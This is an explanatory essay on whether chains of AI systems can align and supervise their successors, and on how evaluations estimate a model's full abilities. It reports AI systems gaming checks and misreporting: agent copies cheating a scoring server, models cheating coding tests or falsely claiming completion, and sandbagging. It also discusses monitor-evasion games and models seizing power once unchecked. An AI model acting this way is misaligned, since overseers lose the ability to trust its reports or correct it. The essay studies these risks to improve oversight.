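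If attempts are independent, a model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 250 attempts. More attempts don't help a model that has no chance of solving the problem.

In 2024, Junlin Wang and colleagues had several open models read and improve on one another's answers. Together, the models scored 65.1% on a test in which an AI judge compares answers to everyday requests, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, then a leading model, scored 57.5%. In 2025, Wenzhe Li and colleagues found that combining several answers from only the best model in such a group scored 6.6 percentage points higher than combining answers from different models. The weaker models lowered the quality of the answers more than their variety improved it.

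The million-move Towers of Hanoi experiment is a more impressive success, but the researchers already knew how to divide that puzzle into identical steps.

In other teams, the models had to divide the work themselves. In June 2025 Anthropic described a research system in which its stronger model at the time, Claude Opus 4, directed several copies of the weaker Claude Sonnet 4. The system did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on the company's internal test. One task, finding all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, could easily be split up by company. The system also used about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat, and Anthropic considered it a poor fit for work in which every agent needs the same context. Because a strong model was in charge, the result shows that weaker models can be useful assistants, which is less than the ladder requires.

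In December 2025, Yubin Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT reported tests of 180 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising a team of agents. Whether a team did better than a single agent depended on the task. On financial analysis, which agents could divide into separate parts, a team with a central coordinator did 80.9% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step changed what was possible next, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

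Yuxuan Li and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing whether one mind has to hold all the parts of an idea. They gave each model in a team some of the facts needed for a decision, so that the team could find the best option only by pooling what its members knew. Teams chose correctly 30.1% of the time, while single models that received all the facts chose correctly 80.7% of the time. The team members could talk to each other freely, but that was not enough for them to match the single models.

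Teams can also do worse than their best member. Aneesh Pappu and colleagues found in 2026 that teams of models did so by up to 37.6%, even when they were told which member was the expert. The members tended to compromise between the expert's view and the other members' views, and larger teams compromised more.

Most of these experiments compared a team with a single agent, so a win for the team supports only the original premise of the ladder. To test the repaired premise, researchers would have to compare a team of weaker models with a team of stronger ones. A project by Nicholas Carlini at Anthropic gives some informal evidence. In February 2026 Carlini reported that 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 had written a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run) of about 100,000 lines, which could compile the core of the Linux operating system. Carlini had tried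 the same project with earlier models, and Opus 4.5, released less than three months before, had produced a compiler that passed large sets of tests but couldn't handle any large real program.

The 16 copies had trouble when they tried to compile Linux, because it was one huge task. Every copy ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so 16 copies achieved no more than one. They could work in parallel again once a person, Carlini, found a way to divide the job. He had an existing compiler handle most of the files, chosen at random, so that each copy met different bugs.

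## Whether each AI can supervise a slightly stronger one

Checking a stronger AI's work may be easier than doing it, so a team that can't match the next AI might still be able to supervise it. Many plans for aligning superintelligence depend on this. People may never be able to check the work of an AI far more capable than they are, but they might manage with one that is only slightly more capable, and that AI could help with the next. The argument is:

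1. People can align a first AI, AI₀.
2. If AIₙ is aligned, it will supervise the training of AIₙ₊₁, which is only slightly more capable, well enough that AIₙ₊₁ is aligned too.
3. Therefore the last AI in the chain, a superintelligence, is aligned.

No AI in the chain has to supervise one far more capable than itself. But each AI must actually align the next, not just be able to, because after one failure a misaligned AI would be supervising the rest of the chain.

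### Iterated amplification and distillation

Paul Christiano, who also defined reachability and obstructions, developed an early version of this plan called iterated amplification and distillation. In a simple form, it works like this:

1. Train a model, A₀, to answer questions as a careful person would after a day's work.
2. Give a person ten copies of A₀. The person divides a hard question into easier ones, hands them to the copies and combines their answers. This is amplification, because the team can answer harder questions than one copy can.
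3. Train a new model, A₁, to give the team's answers by itself. This is distillation, and it packs the team's ability into one model that developers can copy.
4. Repeat the second and third steps with A₁ in place of A₀, then with A₂, and so on.

If A₀ does the work of one person, A₁ does the work of 11, because it replaces a person and ten copies of A₀. A₂ does the work of 111 people and A₆ the work of 1,111,111, although no team ever had more than 11 members. These figures assume that the questions can always be divided and that each new model copies its team perfectly.

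Christiano compared the plan to AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. AlphaGo had a neural network that suggested moves and a search program that used the suggestions to look many moves ahead. The search usually found a better move than the network's first suggestion. The network can then be trained to suggest the better move first, so that the next search starts from better suggestions.

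Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that aligning superintelligence will be extremely difficult, questioned the comparison with Go in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, which includes Christiano's replies. The rules of Go decide who has won, which gives the program an outside standard. Yudkowsky imagined a network without one that picks better moves the longer it runs, but only up to a limit. Training new networks to copy its later states would never get past that limit. Christiano agreed that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually.

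### Aligned parts and an aligned whole

Yudkowsky also objected that a team of aligned agents isn't necessarily aligned as a whole. He used the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a man in a room who knows no Chinese but follows written rules for answering Chinese messages. To people outside, the room seems to understand Chinese. But if they ask what the man would like for dinner, his own taste in food can't affect the answer, because he understands neither the question nor his reply. In the same way, a thousand kind people could each carry out one small part of a harmful plan, and their kindness would make no difference if none of them understood the plan.

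Christiano replied that he had never relied on the claim that aligned parts make an aligned whole. In his view, systems become misaligned because some process inside them optimises for the wrong thing. He wanted to start with weak agents that contain no such process, combine them without introducing one, and repeat.

This avoids the objection, but the step premise now depends on finding a powerful and harmless way to combine agents. Suppose a team generates a million proposals and adopts the one its members rate most highly. Every member may be honest, but if some proposals are good at fooling them, the team will tend to pick one of those. Christiano accepted that aligned agents can run a misaligned process like this, and that his plan works only if they can become more capable without running one. He thought that experiments on simple tasks could help settle whether this is possible.

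Distillation has its own risk, because no model will copy its team perfectly. Yudkowsky gave the example of asking for a program that solves a Rubik's cube. It is easy to test whether the program solves the cube, but much harder to test whether it also does something else, such as secretly sending mobile phone signals. He thought a copy of Christiano that differed only in being 5 IQ points less intelligent would be fairly safe. But a copy that only had to seem human to people could still differ in ways they can't detect. Both copies are close to the original, but on different measures, and a small step on one measure may be a large step on the one that matters for safety.

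Christiano's answer was to have a smarter agent check the model during training, with some way of seeing how the model thinks. The team in the second step of his plan is a natural candidate, since it should be more capable than the model that learns from it. In more recent versions of the argument, the supervisor is usually weaker than the AI it supervises.

### A chain of successors

The AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer set out one of these versions in *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (2025), a reply to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Clymer starts with an AI that reliably follows instructions on research tasks that would take a human expert 12 months, and whose work people can still check. People ask this AI to build one they can trust with 24-month tasks. That AI builds one for harder tasks, and later generations take on work outside research, such as leadership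 and diplomacy. If each generation doubled the task length, ten generations would extend it from one year to 1,024 years.

Clymer suggests two ways a 12-month AI could train a 24-month one. Many copies of the 12-month AI could work together to grade one attempt at a 24-month task. They could also collect hard forecasting questions about past events and hide the outcomes from the AI they are training. The copies could then grade its answers even if they couldn't have made the forecasts themselves.

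The plan also works only if building a trustworthy 24-month AI is a 12-month task. If it were an 18-month task, the chain would stop there unless the copies could divide the work.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the chain fails at the start, because an AI able to solve alignment would be too capable to trust until someone had solved it. Clymer replies that the first AI only has to do one-year research tasks like those it trained on, not surpass humanity's geniuses. A reader objected that Claude still cheated on hour-long programming tasks. Clymer accepts that the first AIs might plot against their developers, but sees no reason to be confident that they will.

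In an earlier exchange, Yudkowsky had compared Clymer's idea to people with an IQ of 60 controlling people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100, and so on up to 140. Clymer accepted the comparison if "controlling" was changed to "creating". People at the bottom couldn't force those at the top to do anything, so every generation would have to want to build a trustworthy successor.

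### Cutting a large change into small ones

AI developers worry about distribution shift, a difference between the situations an AI trained on and those it later faces. An AI that behaves well on office tasks may behave differently when it runs an army. A critic could say that Clymer has only divided one large shift into many small ones, which hides the problem without solving it.

Whether cutting it up helps depends on how the risk of a handover changes with the size of the gap. Suppose an AI has to be 10 units more capable than the first one, and developers can get there in one step or in ten steps of 1 unit each. Here are three possibilities, assuming that the risks at different steps are independent:

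| Risk that a handover across a gap of d units fails | One step of 10 | Ten steps of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% × d² | 10% | about 1% |
| 1% × d | 10% | about 10% |
| 10%, whatever the gap | 10% | about 65% |

If the risk of each handover is proportional to the gap, the critic is right and small steps barely reduce the total risk. If each handover carries a fixed risk, small steps increase the total. Clymer's argument works only if the risk shrinks faster than the gap.

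One reason an AI might be able to supervise a slightly stronger one is that each AI could repair small faults before they grow. Clymer compares alignment to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the middle after a gentle push but is knocked out by a hard one. He says he doesn't know whether alignment works this way.

Clymer replies directly to the critic that the work put into oversight grows with capability. If the newest AIs produce ten times as much research as the last ones, people can't read it all, but the previous generation of AIs can also do much more checking. This is a good answer if the difficulty is the amount of work, but a weaker one if more capable AIs cause new kinds of problem. The reader who objected that Claude still cheated also pointed out that learning to stop AIs inventing facts may hardly help a supervisor stop them flattering their users. As with Carlsmith's ladder,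 extra workers help only if they can do the kind of work the next step requires.

### Many small steps or one large one

OpenAI compared small steps with a large one in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Collin Burns and colleagues. They had a weak model label examples, often wrongly, and trained a stronger model on its labels. The weak model stood for human supervisors and the strong one for a superhuman AI. To score the result, they measured the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

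(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

The ceiling is the strong model's score when it trains on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 80%, and the strong model scores 70% after training on the supervisor's answers, it has recovered half the gap.

The models all belonged to the GPT-4 family, and some students had used many thousands of times more computing power than their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students could recover over 40% when their supervisors were only slightly weaker, but close to nothing when the supervisors were the smallest models. When predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

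Chess was therefore a good task for trying small steps. The team put two models of intermediate size between the supervisor and the final student, and each model trained the next larger one. With one large step, accuracy stopped improving as the students got bigger, but with three smaller steps it kept rising. The same method produced only small gains on the language tasks and none on predicting people's preferences.

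Burns and colleagues attribute the difference to how recovery changed with the size of the gap between supervisor and student. In chess, the student recovered a smaller share of the gap as the gap widened, so smaller gaps helped. On the other tasks, that share stayed about the same or rose. A different technique worked much better on the language tasks. It rewarded the student during training for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted its supervisor's. With this technique, the largest student with the weakest supervisor recovered nearly 80% of the gap instead of about 25%.

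A chain of models, each supervising the next, can keep up with a rising ceiling even if every student falls a little short. Suppose the first supervisor scores at its ceiling, each later model's ceiling is 10 points above the previous model's, and each student recovers 80% of the gap between its supervisor's score and its own ceiling. The first student finishes 2 points below its ceiling, the second 2.4 and the third 2.48, and all later students stay less than 2.5 points below. If students recover only 10% of the gap, the first three finish 9, 17.1 and 24.4 points below. Students recovered about 10% when predicting what people prefer, which is the task closest to how developers train chatbots to behave well.

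The students in these experiments weren't trying to deceive anyone, and they had already learned a lot from text written by people, including people who knew the right answers. A superhuman AI might have abilities that no such text describes, and these could be harder for a weak supervisor to bring out.

### Four games between overseers and opponents

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied opponents that do try to win. They had language models play games in which one side, the Guard, tries to catch or stop the other, called Houdini after the escape artist. They gave each model an Elo rating for its skill in each role. If the Guard's rating is G and Houdini's is H, the Guard wins with probability

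1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

The team then estimated how these ratings change with a model's general ability, which they took from a public ranking of chatbots. They used this estimate to calculate how well a chain would do if each Guard oversaw a slightly stronger Houdini, which then became the next Guard. The chain succeeded only if every Guard won. The table shows the results for a final Houdini 400 points above the first Guard in general ability, using the best number of steps for each game.

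| Game | What the Guard has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | help the other villagers find the secret killer among them | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | spot a fault hidden on purpose in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | stop an AI escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

The debate figure is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

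In a simplified case, adding steps helps at first and then hurts. Suppose skill at a game rises point for point with general ability, and a Guard is 400 points better at the game than an equally capable Houdini. The final Houdini is 800 points above the first Guard in general ability. Supervision succeeds 9% of the time with one step, 25% with two, 33% with four, 23% with ten, and almost never with 100. This Guard loses about one game in eleven even against an equal, so each extra step adds a risk of failure, however small the gap. If the Guard had no advantage over an equal, a single step would be best, with a success rate of 1%.

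Engels and colleagues found that the best number of steps increased with the gap in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, where extra general ability helped the Guard more than Houdini. In Backdoor Code, where it helped Houdini more, two steps were best for a middle range of gaps and one step was best for larger ones.

The percentages are a rough guide at most. The team ran only single games and calculated the chains from fitted curves, assuming that the steps are independent. The models were also playing roles, and inventing an escape in a story is very different from carrying one out. The calculation also assumes that a beaten Houdini can be trusted as a Guard, but catching an AI's tricks once doesn't make it honest. Still, the games suggest that even a supervisor that nearly matches the AI it supervises needs a large advantage, perhaps from seeing how the other AI thinks or from a task that favours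 the defender.

### Letting AIs do the research

Another way to strengthen the supervisors is to have AIs look for better supervision methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a test of this that used the same measure as the OpenAI experiments. Two human researchers first spent seven days improving four of the best known methods. They recovered 23% of the gap, using a supervisor model with about half a billion parameters and a student model with about 4 billion.

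Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then took over. Each had a place to run experiments, a forum for sharing results with the other copies, and a server that scored its ideas. After five days and 800 total hours of work, they had recovered 97% of the gap, at a cost of about $18,000. Giving each copy a different starting point, even a vague one, helped. Without that, the copies soon settled on similar ideas and did much worse, though they still recovered almost three times as much as the people had.

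The best method also worked on tasks the copies hadn't seen, recovering 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The second-best method recovered 75% in mathematics but made coding performance worse. The best method produced no statistically significant improvement when the team tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-sized commercial model. Anthropic thinks the copies tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they have.

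Some of the copies also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak supervisor and told the student to pick that answer. Another was supposed to train a model to predict whether code was correct, but ran the code and read off the result. The team caught these tricks and disqualified them.

These results are good evidence that AIs can speed up alignment research when a computer can score each idea. They are weak evidence for the step premise, because Opus 4.6 was solving a small-scale version of the problem and was far more capable than either of the models it was working on. It also had a server that scored its ideas against the right answers, which an AI aligning its own successor would not have.

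### Work that is hard to check

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, examines a plan in which copies of Agent N work with people to estimate how likely it is that Agent N+1 is scheming, which means pursuing a hidden goal. If the estimate is low enough, developers deploy Agent N+1, and it helps to assess Agent N+2. Bowkis and colleagues argue that even if none of the agents deliberately sabotages the research, the plan could still leave everyone confident that a dangerous AI is safe.

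Their main reason is that people are bad at judging much of alignment research. Nobody can safely test whether an AI would cause a disaster by giving it the chance. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge how well the results apply to the AI they care about. If people reward agents for research that looks right, the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones people don't notice. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being tested that it is taking a test.

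Bowkis and colleagues point out that leading models already cheat or exaggerate on hard tasks. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of cases. It is easy to catch a model falsely claiming to have finished a program, but much harder to catch it falsely claiming that the results of an experiment on a small model apply to a large one.

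Combining several pieces of research can lead to a wrong conclusion even if each piece is sound. Suppose ten papers each use a method that would miss a scheming AI 30% of the time. If the methods fail independently, all ten would miss it about six times in a million. But if there is a 1% chance that all ten papers rely on the same false theory of how AIs behave, and every method fails in that case, the chance that all ten miss it is at least 1%, more than a thousand times higher. Copies of one model are especially likely to share a false theory, and the people who review their work may share it too.

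Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions. Developers could train agents on work that is easier to check and rely on their skills carrying over to harder work, or they could divide hard judgements into easier ones. The research needed for both is unfinished. Confirming that a skill has carried over requires someone who can judge the harder work, and existing methods for dividing up judgements don't include a way to recombine answers whose errors are related.

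Small faults may also build up over many generations without anyone noticing. In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal consider the hypothesis that an aligned AI will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers keep only the versions that score well on a fixed but unreliable test of alignment. If the test misses a kind of fault, it can't stop that fault from getting worse with each change, just as Dummett's observer sees no movement from one second to the next. They don't think this always happens, but they think it is an important reason aligning powerful AI could be difficult.

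### What twenty handovers would do

Suppose each handover has a 98% chance of preserving alignment, provided the earlier ones did. Twenty handovers then preserve it with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. This calculation uses the multiplication rule for long tasks and assumes that each handover adds a new 2% risk. If the 2% is instead the chance that the method doesn't work at all, the whole chain has a 98% chance of preserving alignment. Both figures assume that the first AI was aligned. If that was only 80% likely, the 67% falls to 53%.

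Correcting failures can change the result much more than making each handover slightly safer. If developers catch three-quarters of the failures and undo them before going on, the risk per handover falls to 0.5%, and twenty handovers succeed about 90% of the time. Suppose instead that they never catch a failure immediately, but have a 50% chance at each later handover of noticing it and going back to an aligned version. The chance that the current AI is aligned then never falls below 96%, however long the chain is. But there is still a 33% chance that a misaligned AI will be in place at some point in the first twenty handovers. If it could stop anyone from replacing it, the later corrections would never happen, and the chance of success over twenty handovers would go back to 67%.

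Developers also have to know what to do when they detect a problem. Suppose a tool that reads an AI's reasoning finds that the AI plans to behave well only until it has the job of building its successor. Another researcher told Clymer that training the AI not to think this way would probably just teach it to hide such thoughts better. Clymer suggested using one detection tool in training and a different one to test whether the problem was gone. This works only if an AI that has learned to fool the first tool can't also fool the second.

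Some failures might appear only once it is too late to reverse them. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* calls one of these the King Lear problem, after the king who had to judge how his daughters would treat him once he had given up his power. An AI may behave well while people are in control but differently once it could take control itself, and people can't safely test how it would behave then. Even a tiny increase in capability from one AI to the next could come with an enormous increase in power.

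Clymer's plan delays this moment. The early AIs only do research, and to seize power they would have to disobey instructions on tasks much like those they trained on. He hopes that many generations of careful work will have gone into making an AI trustworthy by the time people put it in charge of something like an army.

Clymer also compares the handover to AI researchers with leaving people in charge, since people also make mistakes, leak secrets and get tired. Even with a 67% chance of success, handing over could be the better choice if human supervisors would do worse. But showing that it is the better choice is much weaker than showing that the superintelligence at the end of the chain will be aligned.

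## What tests in small steps show about an AI's full abilities

Nobody can test everything a new AI can do, so people fill the gaps by reasoning in small steps. One argument is that if a model can do every part of a task, some prompt, tool or extra training will get it to do the whole task. Another is that if the last model was safe and the new one is only slightly more capable, the new one doesn't need a full test. People usually use the first argument to warn that a model is more dangerous than its scores suggest, and the second to save time on testing.

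### From the parts to the whole

A model that can do each part of a task in separate tests might still fail at the whole task. Suppose tests show that a model can find a weakness in a program, write code to exploit it and hide the traces. For each part, there is a setup (a prompt, a set of tools and any extra training) in which the model succeeds. To break into a company's network by itself, the model would need one setup in which it can do all the parts, and the tests don't show that there is one. For example, the best setup for finding weaknesses might fill the model's memory with the program's code and leave no room for the notes it needs later.

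Engineers can often solve this with software that switches between setups. But something then has to decide when to switch, what to pass on and whether the last part worked. These decisions are also parts of the task, but lists of parts tend to leave them out. The model must also be reliable enough to complete all the steps in a row.

Models sometimes fail to combine facts they have learned. In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues asked GPT-3 models questions that combine two facts, such as who won the Masters golf tournament in the year Justin Bieber was born. Even when the models could answer both smaller questions, they got the combined question wrong about 40% of the time, and this rate was no lower for larger models. In 2024, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans trained models on pairs of invented facts, with the two facts in each pair in separate documents. When the models had to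 combine two of these facts without writing anything before the answer, they did no better than chance.

In both experiments, the models did much better when they could write out the intermediate step. They already had the ability, but the first setup hadn't brought it out, which supports the argument from parts to whole. But these tasks had only two parts, and the researchers knew both, so the results are much weaker evidence about a task with hundreds of parts that nobody has listed.

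### Gains from prompts and tools

A small change in how a model is tested can greatly change its score. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added the sentence "Let's think step by step" to a set of arithmetic problems, and a GPT-3 model's score rose from 17.7% to 78.7%.

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) compared such improvements by estimating how much more computing power training would have needed to produce the same gain. Most of the improvements they surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase, and some more than a twentyfold one. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Two fivefold gains would be worth a 25-fold increase if their effects multiplied, but in practice they may overlap. Davidson and colleagues based their estimates on published results from particular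 tests and ran no experiments of their own.

Developers have since built some of these techniques into training, so current models reason step by step without the extra sentence. The setup still greatly affects results. GPT-6 Astra, for example, got very different ARC-AGI scores under two setups.

OpenAI also raised its estimate of Astra's hacking ability as testing continued. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level, which calls for its strictest safeguards. On 1 September, after more evaluations, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

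### Why a score is a lower bound

Someone who lowers a weighted line into a lake at ten places knows that the lake is at least as deep as the deepest reading. It may be much deeper somewhere else. In the same way, let s(e) be a model's score in setup e. Its full ability is the highest score it gets in any setup:

C = max s(e), taken over every possible e.

Testers try only some setups, so their best score can't be higher than the best the model could get with any setup, and it may be well below that. A success shows that the model can do a task, but a failure shows only that a particular setup didn't work.

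This assumes that the score is genuine. A model can get answers right by luck, by cheating, because it saw the questions in training or because the testers gave it too much help. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, described a safeguard in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, a July 2024 interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan. She said testers should develop their prompts and tools on one set of tasks and then measure the model on another. If a setup developed on ten tasks also works on 40 new ones, the testers can't have built the answers to the new tasks into it. Barnes added that the second set should differ from the first about as much as real uses differ from the second.

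OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for managing severe risks, treats any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Developers can follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those who sign it must leave a safety margin for abilities the tests missed, and must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists measures that developers report, including flexible limits on how much text a model can produce in hacking tests and five attempts at each question in some weapons tests.

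### Why failures don't prove a ceiling

Suppose testers try 100 setups and none of them gets the model to do something dangerous. If 3% of all setups worked, a random sample of 100 would miss them only about 5% of the time, so the testers can be fairly confident that the true share is below 3%. But if the true share is one in 1,000, the testers have a 90% chance of finding nothing, and about ten of every 10,000 setups the public later tries will work.

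Real attempts to draw out a model's abilities aren't a random sample of the possible methods. Testing a hundred versions of a prompt gives little evidence of how the model would perform with a new tool. Shrinking gains can be misleading in a similar way. If successive prompts raise a score from 40 to 48, 52 and 54, better prompts may never get it past 56, but fine-tuning might take it to 80.

Barnes said in 2024 that there was no good evidence of upper bounds on what models could do. She would have found it more reassuring if a model couldn't learn a skill that a task clearly needs, such as recognising that a plan isn't working, even after training directly on examples of it. If no amount of training can teach a model that skill, a clever prompt probably can't either. This kind of reassurance is hard to get because models usually do about as well as people once there are enough examples to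 train on.

Another method is to help the model past its failures and see how far it gets. METR's team tested GPT-4 before its release but wasn't allowed to fine-tune it. GPT-4 was bad at using websites, so a person acted as its web browser, describing pages and clicking buttons on request. The testers also corrected mistakes that they expected fine-tuning to fix soon. GPT-4 still failed at the next obstacle. A model that fails even with this much help probably needs several improvements before it becomes dangerous. The result is a soft upper bound that depends on the testers having guessed correctly which improvements were coming.

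The team had also predicted how quickly the public would get GPT-4 to do things the testers hadn't managed. The public did this less than the team expected, which is some evidence that careful testers can get fairly close to a model's real limits. But that evidence covers only one model in 2023 and 2024, and users now have far more ways to extend a model.

### Models that hide their abilities

A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Barnes gave a small-step argument that the models of 2024 weren't doing this as part of a deliberate plan. To do so, they would have had to plan far better without writing out their reasoning than they could in writing. Either that ability would have had to appear in one large jump, or the previous, weaker model would have had to be hiding its abilities too, and Barnes found both implausible.

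This was a good argument about models whose predecessors people understood well. It gets weaker with each generation, because each is further from the last model that was clearly too weak to scheme. Barnes expected sandbagging to become more plausible in future models.

Fine-tuning can reveal some hidden abilities. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good examples was often enough to restore the full ability without the password. But someone has to be able to produce good examples, and there may be no such person if the ability exceeds that of any human.

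Since testers can't prove that a model's abilities stop at a certain level, developers have to decide what to do without that proof. OpenAI explains in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a danger threshold because it couldn't rule this out. This approach puts the burden of proof on anyone claiming that the model is safe, and it means that developers sometimes add safeguards that a model doesn't need.

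### From one model to the next

The EU Code suggests at least 20 working days for most full tests, so it makes sense to skip some for a model that hardly differs from one that has already passed. The problem is deciding which earlier model to compare it with.

Suppose a developer fully tests a model that scores 100 on some capability scale, then exempts any release that improves on its predecessor by less than 15%. If each release is 10% more capable than the one before, every release is exempt, and the eighth scores 214, more than double the score of the only fully tested model. Smaller steps don't prevent this, because gains of 1% still double capability after 70 updates, and exempting each one is even easier to justify.

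If the developer instead compares each release with the last fully tested model, no untested release can be 15% or more ahead of that model. With gains of 10% per release, the first release is exempt, but the second is 21% ahead and needs a full test. If it passes, it becomes the new reference, and the fourth release needs the next test. With gains of 1%, the 15th release is the first to need one.

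Even with a fixed reference, a model might cross a danger line while staying within the allowed gain. If the line is at 200 and the allowed gain is 15%, a model compared with a reference at 100 can reach only 115, but a model compared with a reference at 180 can reach 207. The exemption should therefore get narrower as the tested model gets closer to the line.

Any mistakes in the original test also carry over to the comparison. If the testers missed an ability in the reference model, a new model with the same score will have that ability too, and nobody will know about it in either model. Even if the testers found everything the reference model could do, the same prompts and tools might not bring out everything the new model can do.

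### What the EU Code compares

The EU Code has an exemption of this kind for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The reference model must have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 or have completed the full risk assessment. The new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant quick tests, within a negligible margin of error. The developer must also know of no difference between the models that would materially raise the risk, and foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm.

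A model that qualifies doesn't need tests by outside evaluators, and the developer doesn't have to update its safety report every six months. The developer still has to carry out its own risk assessment before release.

The exemption is easiest to justify when it extends from a stronger model to weaker ones. In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos gives the example of a developer that trains a large, a medium and a small model (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku) at the same time. If the developer shows that Opus is safe and uses similar safeguards for the other two, it has done most of the work of showing that they are safe too. Small gains in ability can't accumulate from one comparison to the next, because each comparison is between a weaker model and the strongest one.

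Upward chains are harder to rule out. The Code allows developers to disregard "minor increases in capabilities" that don't materially raise the risk. If an exempt model could become the next reference, each new model could be slightly more capable than the last, as in the example with 10% gains. The Code has no explicit rule about this, but its wording suggests that an exempt model can't be a reference. The wording refers to parts of the full assessment that an exempt model has skipped, and a reference released after July 2025 must have completed the full assessment. Under the Code, developers should also interpret its rules in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce risk. Still, adding a sentence that says exempt models can't be references would remove the doubt.

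The Code covers reference models that turn out to be unsafe. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped for every model that relied on the first.

### What the developers compare

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, the company publishes a risk report on all its public models every three to six months. Between reports, it publishes an extra analysis if it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. Comparing a release with all of these models, and not just with its predecessor, prevents unexamined gains from adding up. But the documents that accompany ordinary releases can count as public analyses. If each small release came with a brief one, the point of comparison would move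 up each time, so the rule depends on the quality of those analyses. The policy also doesn't quantify "significantly". A 2024 version set the threshold at a fourfold increase in effective computing power since the last comprehensive assessment.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* requires the company to decide every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. It can skip an update if a model's capabilities haven't materially changed since the last update, so several small changes are counted together. It can also skip one if the model is "similarly safe or safer" under the EU Code, or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. Between updates, the company may run quick tests, for example when it releases an updated model, but the framework doesn't require them on a schedule.

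OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* covers every frontier model the company plans to release, but covers smaller updates only if they bring unexpectedly large gains. A footnote adds that a model fine-tuned from one below the "High" danger threshold will ordinarily need no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to think its capabilities have increased significantly. The footnote does not specify whether a tenth round of fine-tuning should be compared with the ninth or with the model OpenAI originally tested. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting this framework after Astra came close to the critical threshold for hacking.

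Google DeepMind relies more on fixed levels. Google DeepMind (2025) describes early-warning evaluations, which look for signs that a model is getting close to a critical level. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), published in April, also has lower "tracked" levels, which trigger an assessment before a model reaches a critical level. A fixed level works even if every step towards it is tiny. In the example, an alarm at 150 would go off at the fifth release, which reaches 161, although that release is only 10% better than the fourth. The developer has to test every release, so the test must be cheap to run.

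Nine companies' policies also include provisions on how often to test, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The right interval depends on how fast capabilities are growing. At the rate METR measured in late 2026, the length of tasks that AI agents can finish grows by almost 80% in three months and more than triples in six. At that rate, a developer that tests every six months would need to set its warning threshold below a third of the dangerous level to be sure a test triggers it before agents reach that level.

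### Whether abilities appear suddenly

All these rules work better if a small gain on a test means a small gain in what the model can do. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected cases where this seemed false. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extending the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. For example, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, but the score rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

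In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the tests. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on a large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring methods. One gives credit only if the whole answer is exactly right, and the other only if the model gives the right option the highest probability.

Suppose a model has to write a ten-digit number. If its mistakes are independent, the multiplication rule for long tasks gives these chances:

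| Chance that each digit is right | Chance that the whole number is right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

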